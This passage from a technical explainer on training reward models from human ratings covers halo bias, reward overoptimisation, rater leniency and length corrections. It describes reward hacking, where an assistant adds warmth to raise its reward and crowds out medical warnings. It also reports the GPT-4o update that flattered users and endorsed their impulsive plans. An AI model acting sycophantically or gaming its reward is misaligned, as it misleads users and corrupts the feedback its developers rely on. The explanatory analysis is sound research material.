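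The simplest case is to generate $n$ replies and keep the one with the highest reward. Suppose that accuracy and tone are unrelated across replies, follow bell curves and have a standard deviation of 1. With the weights of 0.5 and 0.8, the selected reply is on average this far above an ordinary one:

| Replies generated | Accuracy | Tone | Reward's overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
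| 4 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 1.33 | 2.13 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 1.72 | 2.75 | 0.82 |

The overestimate is 0.3 × tone, so it grows as selection gets stricter. With the correct weights, the best of 100 replies would have gained 1.77 in accuracy, but the halo effect reduced that gain by a quarter.

In this example accuracy still improves, and the extra friendliness nearly makes up for the loss under the team's own weights. Real training can go worse. A reply can't be more than fully correct, but an assistant can keep adding warmth. Past some point, adding warmth is the only way left to raise the reward, even if it crowds out the warning about blood pressure. Training also leads the assistant to write replies unlike any the raters saw. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes more generally that regions the comparisons never covered become important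 once developers optimise against the reward.

Zhang and colleagues observed the decline when they trained a small model against an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward. The reward kept rising, while the score from a larger "gold" reward model rose slowly and then fell. When they instead selected the best of up to 405 replies, the gold score fell as the number of replies grew. The gold model is also trained on preference data, so it could share some errors with the smaller reward model, and the true decline might be larger or smaller.

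### The GPT-4o episode

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory worked and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy back. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though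 OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

Adding a useful signal can make a reward increase with flattery, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main reward is quality − 0.3 × flattery, and the thumbs reward is quality + 0.5 × flattery. Both increase with quality, but their average is quality + 0.1 × flattery, so the combined reward increases with flattery even though the main reward still penalises it.

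The tests before release didn't stop the update. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the model because of the user results. The user trial relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. If users like responses that agree with them, that preference raises both the reward in training and the result in the trial, so the trial can't expose that bias.

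OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The episode is therefore good evidence that thumbs data can contribute to sycophancy, but not that it was the main cause.

### Correcting for the rater

The easiest correction, subtracting each rater's average (centring), removes leniency but adds the error in the average itself. If scores vary by $v$ for reasons other than leniency, centring only pays once each rater has scored more than about

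$$n = \frac{v}{\text{var}(L)}$$

replies. With $v$ at 2 and a leniency variance of 0.25, that is eight replies. Centring also removes the absolute level. The team can add the overall average back, but only if it assigned replies to raters at random.

A more cautious method is to fit a model with rater effects, which estimates each rater's leniency but shrinks the estimate when there is little data. With the same variances, a rater whose average is one point too high gets a correction of 0.5 points after eight replies and about 0.9 after 80. In a reward model trained on scores, the loss becomes $(r + L_i - s)^2$, where $r$ is the predicted reward, $L_i$ is the rater's leniency and $s$ is the score. The developers estimate $L_i$ for each rater during training and leave it out when they use the reward. In comparisons, leniency cancels out, but the model can still estimate how consistently each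 rater picks the better reply and give less weight to erratic raters.

Both methods assume that raters differ by a constant. But one rater may give only scores from 1 to 3 while another uses only 6 to 10. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018), Jingyan Wang and Nihar Shah study the extreme case, where each rater may use any scale that gives better items higher scores. They prove that such scores can still be useful when different people rate each item.

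Suppose reply A is better than reply B. A lenient rater would give A a 9 and B a 7, and a severe rater would give A a 3 and B a 2. The team assigns one reply to each rater at random and doesn't know who is lenient, so it sees either A at 9 and B at 2, or B at 7 and A at 3. Always picking the higher score is right half the time. But whatever scales the two raters use, the gap is wider when the lenient rater has the better reply (here, 7 points instead of 4). The team can therefore do better by picking the higher score with a probability that grows with the gap, say 0.5 plus a twentieth of the gap. It is then right with probability 0.85 in the first case and 0.30 in the second, an average of 0.575.

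The guaranteed advantage can be tiny, so this is more a reason to keep the scores than a practical method. The guarantee also requires every rater to put the replies in the right order, which fails if a rater ranks a friendly but wrong reply above a curt but correct one.

### Correcting for length and reliability

Length is easy to measure, so developers often try to remove its influence. ArmoRM, an open reward model from 2024 that predicts several qualities and combines them, subtracts a multiple of its verbosity score $v$ from each quality's reward:

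$$r' = r - \lambda v$$

Its developers chose $\lambda$ so that the corrected reward no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference set of replies.

Like any control for length, this correction removes deserved credit along with the bias. Suppose each extra 100 words of a medical reply add warnings that deserve 0.3 points for caution, and raters give another 0.2 points for the length alone. The correction removes all 0.5 points, so an assistant trained on the corrected ratings has no incentive to include warnings that lengthen its reply. The corrected ratings are also uncorrelated with length only for replies like those in the reference set, and training changes the replies the assistant writes.

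Length may not be the main problem, either. Zhang and colleagues tested ODIN, a method that learns separate rewards for quality and length. In their harder setting, which used prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on, the gold score rose modestly when they selected the best of several replies but fell during reinforcement learning. Once length is no longer rewarded, training can reinforce another shortcut instead.

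Weighting raters by reliability works well against random error. If one rater's errors have a variance of 0.5 and another's have a variance of 2, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give an average with an error variance of 0.40, compared with 0.63 for equal weights. But measuring reliability by agreement can favor a shared bias. If three raters like friendly replies and a pharmacist doesn't, the pharmacist will get the least weight. Filtering out inconsistent raters is the same method with weights of one and zero. It is safer to base the weights on how often each rater is right about pairs with a known answer, such as two versions of a reply, one of which contains a dangerous error.

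### Errors that remain after collection

Each of these corrections compares one part of the data with another, so it can't detect an error that is the same throughout. Take any amount $d_j$ from the shared bias on reply *j* and add it to the true quality:

$$(Q_j + d_j) + L_i + (B_j - d_j) + E_{ij} = Q_j + L_i + B_j + E_{ij}$$

The ratings are identical either way, so analyzing them can't show which version is true. Other errors can't be corrected later because the form never recorded the information needed, or because the team collected the ratings in a way that mixes two causes.

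| Error | Why the ratings can't correct it | What the team would have to collect |
|---|---|---|
| All raters favour a confident tone | the bias looks like quality | edited pairs, or an expert's check |
| One rater scored every reply about rashes | severity and poor replies look the same | scores from other raters on some of those replies |
| Good and excellent replies all got the top score | the difference was never recorded | new ratings on a scale with more room at the top |
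| Comparisons didn't ask whether both replies were unsafe | the winner reveals nothing about the level | acceptability ratings for single replies |
| Raters took "cautious" to mean "hesitant" | the scores measure another quality | new ratings with a clearer definition |
| The trained assistant writes replies unlike any that raters saw | the reward there is an extrapolation | ratings of the new replies |

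The team doesn't always have to rate everything again. If a few hundred edited pairs give a stable estimate of the halo, the team can adjust the weights on the existing scores. A wrong definition requires new ratings, because no adjustment can turn ratings of hesitation into ratings of caution. The last row of the table applies even to perfect ratings, so the team should keep part of its budget for rating replies that the assistant writes during training.
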